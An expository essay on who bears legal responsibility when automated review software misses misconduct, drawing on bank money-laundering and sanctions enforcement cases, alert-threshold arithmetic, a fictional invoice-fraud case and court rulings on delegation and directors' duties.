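# Who Answers When Automated Review Misses Misconduct: The Responsibility of Funders, Executives and Approvers

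## The roles, the duties and the tools

Automated review uses software to examine records or conduct and decide what a human will see. Banks use it to check payments, companies to check expense claims and staff messages, grant-makers to check their grantees' spending, and AI developers to check the actions of their own models. The software may apply fixed rules or be an AI model. It covers far more than people could read, but it sometimes misses misconduct. The people who relied on it may then have to explain themselves to a regulator, a court, a professional body or whoever lost money.

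Laws that predate AI mostly settle who must explain why automated review missed misconduct. Most of the precedents come from the United States and the United Kingdom, with some from Australia and the European Union. Regulators have applied some of the rules to software. Nobody has yet applied the others, so extending them to software is an inference from cases about human assistants, paper files and outside contractors.

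*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum may question and judge them, and consequences may follow. A program can cause a failure but cannot fill the actor's role in this relation, so the one who answers for the failure is always a person or an organisation.

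### Funders, executives and approvers

An overseer is a person or body with a duty to prevent, detect or act on misconduct by others. Overseers differ in what they control.

Funders, such as grant-makers, investors and parent companies, supply money and may set conditions on it. They can ask for accounts, reserve a right to audit, hold back the next payment or withdraw. They seldom see individual invoices and have little say over which software the recipient buys unless they wrote that into the agreement.

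An executive is a director or senior officer who decides how to organise and resource oversight. Executives control its design by choosing which tool the organisation buys, what the tool looks for, how sensitive it is, and how many people have time to read its output.

An approver is a person whose signature or click is required before something proceeds or a case closes. Approvers can refuse or ask for more information, but they often control little beyond the decision in front of them. Someone else has usually chosen their tool and set their workload.

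GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sorts people in a similar way in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that federal agencies follow for their own controls. An oversight body watches over how management designs and runs the controls, management is directly responsible for whether they work, and other personnel help operate them and report problems. Executives belong to the oversight body or to management, and many approvers are other personnel. Funders are not on the list because they are outside the organisation they pay. When an agency is itself the funder, through loans or grants, GAO says it may have oversight responsibilities for the recipients.

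A person's role depends on what they do, whatever their job title. The head of a small charity may act as both executive and approver. A compliance officer who signs off a change to the software's settings is formally an approver, but has an executive's kind of power because the change affects every later decision.

### One item through automated review

Banking has the best-documented version of the process. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction above a set value involves illegal funds or evades the reporting rules. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, covers each step from the raw data to that report.

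Suppose a customer deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over 15 days, $30,000 in all. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to avoid the report is known as structuring.

**Data in.** The monitoring software takes the ten deposits from the bank's main processing system, along with the bank's records on the customer. No later stage can examine a deposit that is missing from this feed.

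**Score.** A rule-based system compares the deposits with conditions the vendor or the bank has written. A rule that flags only totals above $10,000 in a day misses these deposits, but one that adds up small deposits over 15 days detects the pattern. An adaptive system compares the customer with their own history or with similar customers, and can score how unusual the activity looks.

**Threshold.** The threshold *t* is the score above which the software raises an alert, so a human sees an item only when its score *s* is greater than *t*. In a simple rule, the threshold is part of the rule itself, such as the $10,000 or the 15 days. Lowering *t* sends more honest customers to the analysts, while raising it lets more misconduct through, so no setting is neutral. FFIEC expects management to choose the thresholds, document them, be able to explain them and test them from time to time. It also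 expects the system to be independently validated. Chaturvedi and colleagues, discussing software that detects false statements by language models, call the choice "not only a technical decision but an accountability decision" because it trades false alarms against misses. The same reasoning applies to software that monitors cash deposits.

An **alert** is an item that the software passes to a person for examination. It is not yet a finding. An inheritance or a house sale can trigger an alert. The period for filing a report, normally 30 days, starts when a person determines, after an appropriate review, that the activity is suspicious, not when the software flags it. The review must still finish within a reasonable time.

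**Human decision.** An analyst reads the customer's file, searches outside sources and recommends filing or not filing. The case then typically goes to the approver, a person or committee that makes the final decision. The examiners' manual advises banks to record their reasons even when they decide not to file. But in October 2025, US regulators, including the credit union regulator NCUA, jointly told institutions that they have no obligation to document a decision not to file (NCUA, 2025). A bank that keeps no record may find years later that nobody can reconstruct why an approver closed an alert.

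**Escalation.** When a bank files repeated reports on one account, senior management and legal staff should decide whether to keep the customer. The bank should telephone law enforcement immediately about urgent matters. The board or one of its committees learns that the bank has filed reports, but need not see them.

A missed case is misconduct that produced no alert, or whose alert someone wrongly closed. Each stage of review can miss cases in its own way, for example through a gap in the data or an overworked analyst. The stage affects who is responsible, because different people control different stages. An executive is more naturally responsible for the alert threshold, and an approver for a wrongly closed alert.

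### Who bears the consequences

Organisational liability means the company, bank or charity itself pays a penalty or compensation. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for breaching money-laundering and sanctions law.

Personal liability falls on a named person. In February 2026 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), settled with an individual who paid $3,777,000 over 20 apparent violations of the Syrian sanctions, committed while serving as an officer and board member of four Syrian real-estate companies. That person had taken part in the prohibited business, so the case differs from one that would hold an officer liable for failing to notice what other people did.

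Professional discipline affects a person's standing or right to practise. A professional body might suspend an accountant who signed off accounts without doing the checks, even if no client lost money.

These consequences are independent of each other. An organisation can pay while every individual keeps their job and licence, and a lawyer can face discipline over a matter that cost the firm nothing.

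### How much fault the law requires

Whether a missed case leads to any of these consequences depends heavily on the standard of fault. Legal systems define fault differently, but the main steps are these.

| Standard | What the accuser must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The prohibited event happened | A broker serves a customer in a sanctioned country because its location filter was off |
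| Negligence | A competent person in that position would have acted differently | A manager never tests a filter that any competent manager would have tested |
| Recklessness | The person ignored a serious and obvious risk | An executive learns that half of all payments bypass the software and does nothing for a year |
| Bad faith | The person consciously disregarded the duty or acted dishonestly | A director orders staff to silence alerts about a profitable client |

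US sanctions law is in the top row of the table. *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes compliance as strict liability, with wilfulness relevant to how the authorities respond. The broker in the table is TradeStation, a Florida brokerage. In June 2021 an employee turned off a firewall to install an update and failed to turn it back on. A backup filter had not worked on the firm's mobile platform since 2018. Over the next year customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645, from which the firm earned less than $2,000. Because TradeStation reported itself and OFAC (2026) judged the case non-egregious, the base penalty was half the value of the trades, or $2,221,322. The parties settled for half of that, $1,110,661.

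Fault still mattered, but only to the size of the penalty. OFAC counted it against TradeStation that the firm had received a warning letter about its location filters earlier in 2021 and still had no effective test of them. It gave the firm credit for prompt repairs and cooperation. Under strict liability, then, taking care is not a complete defence, but it may make the penalty much smaller.

Negligence often appears under other names. Financial regulation often requires "reasonable steps", meaning what a competent person in the same post would have done. Someone who took those steps has met the standard even if misconduct occurred. The duty to report suspicious transactions has a similar element. A bank must report what it "has reason to suspect", so it can breach the duty without suspecting anything if the facts it held should have made it suspicious.

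Bank of America admitted that it "willfully" violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US money-laundering statute. In civil cases under the Act, that word covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that the government has only to show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, and need not show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. The same test applies to individuals.

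Bad faith is the hardest to prove, so requiring it protects overseers the most. It also limits one protection for banks. FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to file a particular report if the bank followed an existing decision process and decided not to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. "Significant" leaves examiners considerable discretion, and the instruction governs only their criticism, not what a court might hold.

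The same events can fall under more than one standard. Bank of America faced strict liability for forbidden payments and the recklessness test for its money-laundering controls, in settlements that the authorities announced on the same day.

### Handing over a task and handing over responsibility

An overseer who buys monitoring software delegates the monitoring to the software or the vendor's staff, but usually remains responsible for the result.

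In sanctions screening, for example, a bank compares customers and payments with the government's list of blocked people and companies. Many banks get the list as a file from a vendor. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions enforcement blog, reports that Bank of America's file missed changes to the list for about five weeks in 2023 because of a human error at a vendor. The bank processed six transactions worth $100,828 for blocked entities. Although the vendor made the mistake, those transactions were among the 475 apparent violations that the bank paid $11,662,930 to settle. Bank of America was also slow to notice the error, catching it about a month after another American bank had blocked one of the payments.

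GAO says management "retains responsibility for the effectiveness of controls" over work it assigns to outside providers. Managers therefore need, in GAO's view, to understand the provider's controls and may need to add their own. GAO also says its principles stay the same when an organisation uses information technology, though the design of the controls may change. These principles are a standard for running public bodies and do not by themselves make anyone liable to pay. The law imposes liability in a similar way when a duty is non-delegable, which means that the person who owes the duty can have someone else perform it but remains liable for failure. Not every duty is non-delegable, and the rules on delegation vary with the duty.

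Keeping responsibility while losing control is uncomfortable, and AI tools make it more so. A company that deploys a tool built on another firm's language model cannot give orders to that firm. Chaturvedi and colleagues say it can instead choose a different model, negotiate the contract and rely on whatever duties regulation places on the provider. They think accountability fails most often between the company and the provider, a judgement drawn from literature that contains few studies of real deployments.

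### A fictional case

In an invented case, the Pellworth Foundation gives Osier Research, a sixty-person company, $4 million over three years to study battery recycling. The case is not set in a particular country because who is responsible may depend on the law. The grant agreement requires yearly accounts and "appropriate controls" on spending. It also gives the foundation a right to audit, which the foundation has never used.

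Osier's chief executive buys a monitoring tool that scores every supplier invoice from 0 to 100. He keeps the vendor's default threshold of 80 and, to save money, declines an offer to test the tool on two years of old invoices. Each Monday the compliance manager, who also handles contracts and data protection, receives a report with the number of invoices examined, about a dozen alerts and a button marked "approve". She spends ten minutes on the report and clicks the button.

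Osier's head of purchasing, meanwhile, has set up a sham supplier. Over 14 months he submits 38 invoices, each under $10,000 and totaling $338,000, for materials that never arrive. The tool gives 37 of them scores between 58 and 74, so they raise no alert. The other repeats an earlier invoice number, so it scores 83 and raises an alert. The compliance manager emails the head of purchasing, who blames a typing error, and she closes the alert. A threshold of 55 would have flagged all 38 for her, along with about ninety honest invoices a week.

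In the tenth month, a bookkeeper mentions to the chief executive that the supplier's address is a block of flats. This may be a red flag, meaning information that should have led an overseer to inquire further. The chief executive replies that the tool would have caught anything odd. The foundation receives yearly accounts in which Osier states that it uses AI to monitor all its payments. A programme officer reads this, is reassured and releases the next instalment.

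An outside auditor uncovers the scheme in the fifteenth month by trying to phone the supplier. By then the money is gone. Nobody at the foundation knew of the fraud while it was happening, and neither did the chief executive or the compliance manager.

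## How automated review misses misconduct

Osier's software scored all 38 false invoices. Some banks have done worse because their software never received the data or received it wrongly labelled. Others had the data but set the threshold too high, or closed the alerts that came through. Each of these failures involved a decision that someone had made or put off.

### Transactions nobody monitored

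TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the US Justice Department. It failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. It also gave too little scrutiny to payments between individuals through services such as Venmo and Zelle, including some that pointed to human trafficking. FinCEN fined the bank a record $1.3 billion in October 2024.

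FinCEN found that TD knew its programme was neither designed nor funded for the risks the bank faced. Leaving a type of payment out of monitoring saves the cost of writing rules for it and reading the alerts those rules would raise, and only an executive can make that saving.

Staff could have noticed some of the laundering without any software. Da Ying Sze, who pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to hide drug money, moved more than $400 million through TD between 2017 and 2021. Most of it was cash, often carried into branches in bags. TD failed to identify Sze in more than 500 of the reports it filed on large cash transactions. As part of the settlement, FinCEN imposed its first "accountability review", in which an independent reviewer assesses which employees took part in certain failures or did not pass on warnings. The reviewer makes recommendations to the bank, so any consequences for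 those employees depend largely on their employer.

A gap in coverage can also persist after an official warning. Troutman, a law firm, describes a $125 million FinCEN penalty against a US broker-dealer, the largest penalty such a firm has faced under the Bank Secrecy Act. A 2018 consent order had identified faults in the firm's automated monitoring, so whoever ran the firm afterwards could hardly claim not to know about them. The firm did not fix the faults, and more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored.

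In a similar-looking case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined American Express's bank $350 million in October 2026. It found that the bank had failed over a decade to identify and properly report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering, in which criminals disguise the movement of money as payment for goods. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to too few resources, staff without enough expertise, gaps in internal controls, and weak testing and training. The bank's risk assessment also focused on its narrow range of deposit accounts and gave too little weight to credit and charge cards, its main business. The regulators did not trace the failure to a software fault. BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient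 anti-money laundering program* (2026) reports much the same causes and adds that the company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The OCC described "systemic breakdowns" in monitoring, so software may have played some part, but the penalty was mainly for people's decisions about where to look and whom to hire to do it. A risk assessment normally guides what the monitoring rules search for, so even flawless software based on this one would probably have monitored the wrong products.

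### Data that goes missing or arrives wrong

Metro Bank, a British bank, switched on a monitoring system in June 2016. Its requirements for the system included real-time monitoring of all retail and commercial transactions. The system took in customer, account and transaction records, but it rejected any transaction whose account record it did not already hold.

Metro Bank's program for collecting new account records searched for a timestamp one day before processing, but the records carried one from the day after, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record never reached the monitoring system. The system then rejected that day's transactions and all later ones until something updated the record. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions, worth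 £31.5 billion, before the bank fixed it in July 2019. Including transactions missed because records were rejected for other reasons, more than 60 million transactions worth £51 billion went unmonitored over four and a half years, about 6% of the bank's transactions by number.

Metro's managers would have seen nothing unusual, because a transaction that never loads cannot raise an alert. The bank first compared its accounts with those in the monitoring system in July 2019, and found about 238,000 missing. Only in December 2020 did it begin a daily check that every record was accounted for:

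*records sent = records loaded + records rejected*

The check does not flag transactions that the system rejects because the account record is missing. These still count on the right-hand side, so the totals balance however many there are. Someone also has to examine the rejected records, and at Metro nobody did so regularly for accounts and transactions. Until December 2020 the rejected records also included internal transactions that needed no monitoring, which hid how many customer payments had been rejected.

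Junior staff noticed a problem, investigated the rejected records in 2017 and 2018, and tried to interest senior colleagues. In January 2018 the committee that oversaw financial crime agreed to a review, but it dropped the decision from the final minutes, intending to return to the issue once the bank understood it better. The committee did not discuss it again until April 2019, when tests of an unrelated upgrade exposed the date error. This omission matters more for responsibility than the date error does, because a competent bank plans for programming mistakes, and dropping the review from the minutes left nobody tracking the warning.

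The FCA fined Metro £16,675,200, after a 30% discount for settling. When the bank finally ran its monitoring rules on the missing accounts, they produced 15,108 alerts, which led to 153 new suspicious activity reports. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same group, so other checks had probably caught much of the suspicious activity. The fix itself had a coding error, which left out more than 1,400 customers until an audit found it.

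Starling, another British bank, had a screening system that was supposed to compare customers with everyone on the UK's consolidated list of people under financial sanctions. According to *Enforcement Watch*, from the law firm Foot Anstey, a misconfiguration dating from July 2017 limited the comparison to people with UK citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people listed. The system produced no alerts on individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023.

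A bank with millions of customers should expect at least some false matches on common names, so seven months without an alert was itself a warning. A simple test would also have exposed the fault, because the system had an almost 99% chance of missing a listed name picked at random. Starling's executives may not have known enough to ask for such a test. Stephenson Harwood's *Starling Bank fined £29 million for financial crime systems and controls failings* quotes an internal review that found an apparent "capability gap" among those governing the bank, who did not sufficiently understand how it used the list. According to FCA figures, Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The fine also covered Starling's breach of an agreement with the regulator not to open accounts for high-risk customers; the FCA (2024) found that it had opened 54,359.

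The Independent reported that prosecutors said in court that NatWest's monitoring system had recorded direct cash deposits as cheques from 2008 to March 2017. The system applied less stringent rules to cheques. The error affected about £165 million paid in by one company, Fowler Oldfield. Metro's count of records would not have revealed the error, because no record was missing. NatWest could have found it by tracing a few known cash deposits from the branch counter into the monitoring system.

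### A score of 20

Bank of America used a program called Event Processor to filter the signals from its monitoring rules before a person reviewed them. The program sorted the signals into "Event Groups" and gave each group a risk score. Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. The companies called the individual signals alerts, but an alert in a lower-scoring group did not lead to an investigation.

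InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Internal analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below the threshold of 20 would have led to suspicious activity reports if investigated, but Merrill and its parent did not lower the threshold until December 2023. Merrill meanwhile failed to file hundreds of reports on transactions totaling hundreds of millions of dollars, including large round-number wires, cash deposits that looked structured, and activity in accounts that had already been reviewed.

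The two companies lowered the threshold, then reviewed the neglected groups and filed many reports, which supports the early analyses. Merrill paid $7.5 million in June 2026 and neither admitted nor denied the findings. It was the firm's third such case since 2017.

Merrill had handed most of this work to its parent's programme, so the people who chose the number 20 may not have worked for Merrill. The SEC still charged Merrill, because US rules place the reporting duty on the broker-dealer.

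FinCEN fined Merrill's parent, Bank of America, $1.2 billion in October 2026 for conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. Unlike Merrill, the bank admitted the findings, including that it had failed to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, check the accounts it held for foreign financial institutions and file suspicious activity reports, according to *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026). MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains that FinCEN credited a separate $750 million OCC penalty against its own, so the two total $1.2 billion.

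These failings went far beyond one badly chosen number. The OCC's December 2024 order against the bank had also named "transaction monitoring and models" alongside governance, staffing, internal audit and training (OCC, 2024). The smaller Merrill case is more useful for studying thresholds because it involves a single setting and gives a date by which the firm knew that setting was causing misses.

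### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose that a bank's software scores 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. At the threshold the bank first chooses, the software flags 80% of the illicit transactions and 1% of the honest ones:

*0.80 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 800 + 9,990 = 10,790 alerts*

The other 200 illicit transactions are missed cases. But the bank's staff can examine only 5,000 alerts, so a manager raises the threshold until the software flags 55% of the illicit transactions and 0.445% of the honest ones:

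*0.55 × 1,000 + 0.00445 × 999,000 ≈ 550 + 4,446 = 4,996 alerts*

The staff can now read everything they receive, and the number of missed cases has risen to 450.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Band between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 10,790 | 4,996 | 5,794 |
| Illicit | 800 | 550 | 250 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 4,446 | 5,544 |
| Items read to find one illicit transaction | 13.5 | 9.1 | 23.2 |

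The software is just as good as before. It scored each of the 250 extra missed cases higher than 99% of the honest transactions, and at the old setting it would have sent them all to a human, so only the first 200 misses come from the tool's limits.

With a fixed number of staff, the manager made the better choice by raising the threshold. If the bank had kept the lower threshold and its staff had read 5,000 of the alerts at random, they would have found about 371 illicit transactions and missed 629. The 250 extra misses result from the decision to pay for only 5,000 reviews, which an executive probably made in a budget meeting where nobody mentioned missed cases. U.S. Bank, for example, capped its alerts to suit its staffing.

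At half an hour per item, reading the 5,794 items in the band would take about 2,900 hours, or less than two people's working year. Finding an illicit transaction in the band also takes more than twice as many reviews as finding one above the higher threshold. An executive might reasonably decide that the bank has better uses for its money than more staff, but needs some idea of how much misconduct is in the band to make that judgement.

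### Testing below the threshold

Real banks do not know how many of their transactions are illicit. The executives in the example would see 4,996 alerts, all read on time, and the system would appear to be working well.

They could find out more by drawing 200 items at random from the band and having analysts examine them as if they were alerts. Since 250 of the 5,794 items are illicit, or 4.3%, the analysts should find about nine. The number would usually fall between three and 14, and the probability of finding none is about one in 8,000. If they found nine, the bank could estimate that the whole band held about 260. The test takes 4% of the staff's capacity and assumes that the analysts recognise the illicit transactions they examine.

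This works because the band is narrow and has a relatively high rate of misconduct. The bank learns little from it about the 200 illicit transactions below the lower threshold, which are scattered among 989,210 items, or roughly one in 5,000. A sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none of them, and the bank would need to examine about 15,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding one. It would do better to look for those cases by following up tip-offs or planting test transactions that imitate known schemes. No sample of scored items can reveal payments that never reached the software, as happened at TD and Metro.

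Osier's false invoices would have been harder to find than the transactions in the example. Over the 14 months, 37 of them scored between 55 and the vendor's threshold of 80, as did roughly 5,000 honest invoices. A random sample of 200 from that range would have had about a three-in-four chance of including at least one false invoice. One would have been enough to expose the others if the reviewer had telephoned the supplier, since all of them came from the same sham company.

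Merrill's internal analyses amounted to this kind of test, and they worked, but the firm left the threshold where it was. An executive who never tests may be negligent, but one who has read that reportable cases lie below the threshold and leaves it alone for years without a good reason is much closer to recklessness. This gives cautious executives a bad incentive to avoid testing, which is one reason for regulators to require it. The FFIEC expects banks to test their thresholds from time to time, which removes some of the benefit of not knowing.

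### Alerts that nobody followed up

An alert achieves nothing until someone reads it. TD allowed large backlogs of potentially suspicious activity to build up, and FinCEN complained that this kept information from the police. A backlog shows up in management reports, whereas a high threshold for raising alerts hides the same shortage of staff.

Some banks also use software to close alerts. Willkie (2026), a law firm, described an OCC order against CFSB, a US bank whose automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". Some of those alerts should have been reviewed further. Triage software adds a second threshold, and someone has to choose its settings too. The bank could test it the same way, by having analysts reopen a random sample of the alerts it closed.

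NatWest staff dismissed alerts about a customer, Fowler Oldfield. The bank had expected the company to turn over £15 million a year, but it deposited £365 million in all, £264 million of it in cash. Although deposits were mislabelled, the monitoring system raised ten alerts on the company, and staff made 11 internal reports of possible money laundering. Willkie notes that colleagues did not challenge the relationship manager, who explained the activity as consistent with what the bank knew about the customer. NatWest sent no suspicious activity report on the company until 2016, after it learned of a police investigation.

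This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without adequate checking. The machine flagged the problem and people took a colleague's word over it, much as Osier's compliance manager took the word of the head of purchasing. A relationship manager's explanation is useful evidence, but the manager may want to keep the customer and may be embarrassed to have misjudged them. Someone else has to check the explanation against bank records or outside sources.

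NatWest pleaded guilty to failing to monitor an account properly between November 2012 and June 2016. The bank's own barrister told the court that the activity "did not go under the radar". In *FCA v Natwest Sentencing remarks* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2021), the judge recorded the case as the first criminal conviction of a bank under the UK's 2007 money-laundering regulations.

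## What an overseer may delegate and what remains

Most of the law on delegation comes from cases about overseers who relied on people, such as contractors, warehouse managers and accountants, rather than on software. Judges have usually accepted delegation, because directors and executives cannot personally check every payment or warehouse, and have asked what the overseer still had to do after handing over the work. Their answers depend on who was hurt, which law applies and what the overseer already knew.

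### Handing over the work but keeping the duty

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson in Essex, England, and suffered a serious brain injury. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, who were not employees of the county council responsible for the school. English law normally makes employers liable for the negligence of their employees but not of their contractors, and the lower courts struck out the claim that the council must answer for any negligence by the two women.

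In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court reinstated the claim against the council. Lord Sumption explained that some duties require the person who owes them to ensure that whoever does the work takes care, as well as taking care themselves. The council could delegate the swimming lessons, but it kept its duty to the pupils. If a trial showed that the teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent, the council would be liable however carefully it had chosen the contractor.

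Sumption wanted to keep non-delegable duties exceptional. Leaving aside some old cases about highways and unusually hazardous work, he set five conditions:

1. The victim is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
2. An existing relationship places the victim in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
3. The victim has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
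4. The defendant has delegated part of the duty, along with the control over the victim that goes with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in the delegated task itself and not in something incidental.

Few uses of automated review would meet all five conditions, because a bank's customers and a company's shareholders are not in anyone's custody. A care home that relies on cameras and software to detect abuse of its residents comes closer. Even there, the fifth condition is hard to apply because software cannot be negligent, so the resident would have to find a person who was, perhaps an engineer at the vendor. If the vendor was not careless, the resident would have to show that the home itself was careless to rely on the software.

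Regulated firms are more likely to encounter this rule in legislation. Sumption noted that the same result follows when a statute places a positive duty on someone personally and that person delegates the work. In much the same way, Merrill kept its duty to report suspicious transactions even though its parent did the monitoring.

The wording of the duty still matters. Sumption approved an earlier decision that an education authority was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm it had hired to drive children to school, because the authority had a duty only to arrange and pay for the transport. By the same reasoning, an overseer who must monitor payments keeps that duty after buying software, but one who must only arrange for monitoring may have done enough by choosing a competent vendor. A court could read Osier's promise of "appropriate controls" as either kind of duty.

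### Trusting "dependable subordinates"

American food and drug law goes further and can hold an executive criminally liable for what others in the company did. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. In the early 1940s a jury convicted him of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, although it could not agree on whether the company was guilty. The drugs included digitalis, a heart medicine, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *U. S. v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co., Inc., and Joseph H. Dotterweich*. Nobody showed that Dotterweich knew anything was wrong with them.

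The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Justice Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment commits the offence, even if they are unaware of any wrongdoing. He accepted that this could be harsh, but thought Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger, because the public could not. He refused to say which employees have a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that the statute never mentioned corporate officers. An executive deciding how much to spend on oversight has reason to sympathise with Murphy, since Frankfurter's test gives little idea in advance of who is at risk.

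John Park's case tested how far delegating work could excuse an executive. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rodent droppings along the walls and on packages, gaps under the doors, and a rodent-chewed hole in a bale of Jell-O. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still held contaminated food.

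Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He told the jury that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". When the January letter came, he asked the company's vice president for legal affairs about it and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

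The Supreme Court upheld this conviction too. Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, held that responsible officers must look for violations and correct them, and above all must put measures in place to prevent them. Prosecutors can take a case to the jury once they show that an officer had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not. The statute does not require what is "objectively impossible", so the officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless. If he offers evidence of that, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

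Park's trust in his staff failed as a defence because of the 1970 letter. Apart from the division's vice president, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. Burger reasoned that the letter had put Park on notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation, and Park conceded that the system "wasn't working perfectly". An executive who learns that a monitoring tool has failed in one division but leaves the same tool and team in charge of another is in a similar position.

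Courts still apply the doctrine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak. But the doctrine applies mainly to food, drug and environmental laws, and American law has no general crime of failing to detect misconduct. Within those fields, the doctrine would need little change to cover cases involving software. The food statute concerns the condition of the food, so a company president who relied on an AI system to spot contamination would still have to answer, as Park did, for what he had the power to prevent.

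### The duty to supervise

British courts reached a related conclusion in company law after Barings, then the UK's oldest investment bank, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, was supposed to exploit small price differences between markets. He reported large profits but lost about £827 million, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1. The government then asked the High Court to disqualify several directors from running companies.

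The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, sets out the three propositions that Mr Justice Jonathan Parker applied in *Re Barings (No 5)*. Directors must acquire and keep enough knowledge of the business to do their job. They may delegate tasks and may trust the people below them "to a reasonable extent", but must still supervise the delegated work. How much supervision the law requires depends on the facts, including the director's role. Parker also expected more from directors who earned more.

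Three directors had fallen well short of what was required of them. They let Leeson run both the trading and the back office, which settles and records trades. Nobody objectively assessed his business, despite its unusually high reported profits. Staff in London sent the Singapore office about £300 million without challenging Leeson's growing requests for cash. Parker disqualified the three for four, five and six years, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

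Barings' directors relied on figures from an office that Leeson controlled. Executives do something similar when their only evidence that monitoring software works comes from the software itself. At Starling, that evidence was seven months without an alert. Under Parker's test, executives would probably have to know what the software is supposed to detect, so that they can recognise an implausible result, and get some evidence about its performance from another source. They would not have to read the code.

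That is an inference, but regulators have applied a similar idea to outsourced technology. One fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, over his supervision of a supplier. Disqualification has a narrower reach, because the provision used in Barings applies only to directors of companies that have become insolvent. However, the government does not have to prove that the director's conduct caused any loss.

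Supervision also means responding when someone else raises the alarm. *Delegation or abdication?* (2005), by the law firm CMS, describes the disqualification of two directors of Finelist, a former listed company, for three and four years. One was its chief executive. The other, a senior non-executive who chaired the audit committee, had failed to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and about the finance director. Osier's chief executive made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when he dismissed the bookkeeper's warning.

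### Approvals that a director must give in person

The law sometimes assigns a decision to particular people and requires them to consider it for themselves. The Australian property group Centro published accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and omitted Centro's guarantee of about US$1.75 billion of another company's short-term debts. A sister group's accounts misclassified a further A$500 million. Staff had prepared the accounts, and the directors approved them at a board meeting in September 2007.

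Justice Middleton (2011), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and noted that nobody had suggested they were wrong to trust the people they relied on. He still found that all seven had breached their duty of care. Australian law specifically requires the board to approve the accounts, so each director had to read and understand them and compare them with his own knowledge of the company. The directors knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees, so a careful reading would have prompted questions.

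Middleton allowed directors to leave the preparation of the accounts to others. They did not have to be accountants or check data outside their own knowledge. *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, points out that the error was a large liability placed in the wrong category, not a mistake hidden in line items or notes. Directors who missed a subtler error might therefore have a better defence.

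The directors also complained of information overload. Middleton answered that a board can control the information it receives, and can take more time when there is a lot to read. That reasoning would also count against an executive who sends an approver more alerts than anyone could examine.

IAS Plus' *Australian court case sheds light on directors' responsibilities* (2011) reported the court's penalty orders in early September. The court imposed modest penalties, fining the chief executive A$30,000 and banning the finance chief from managing companies for two years. It did not fine the non-executive directors.

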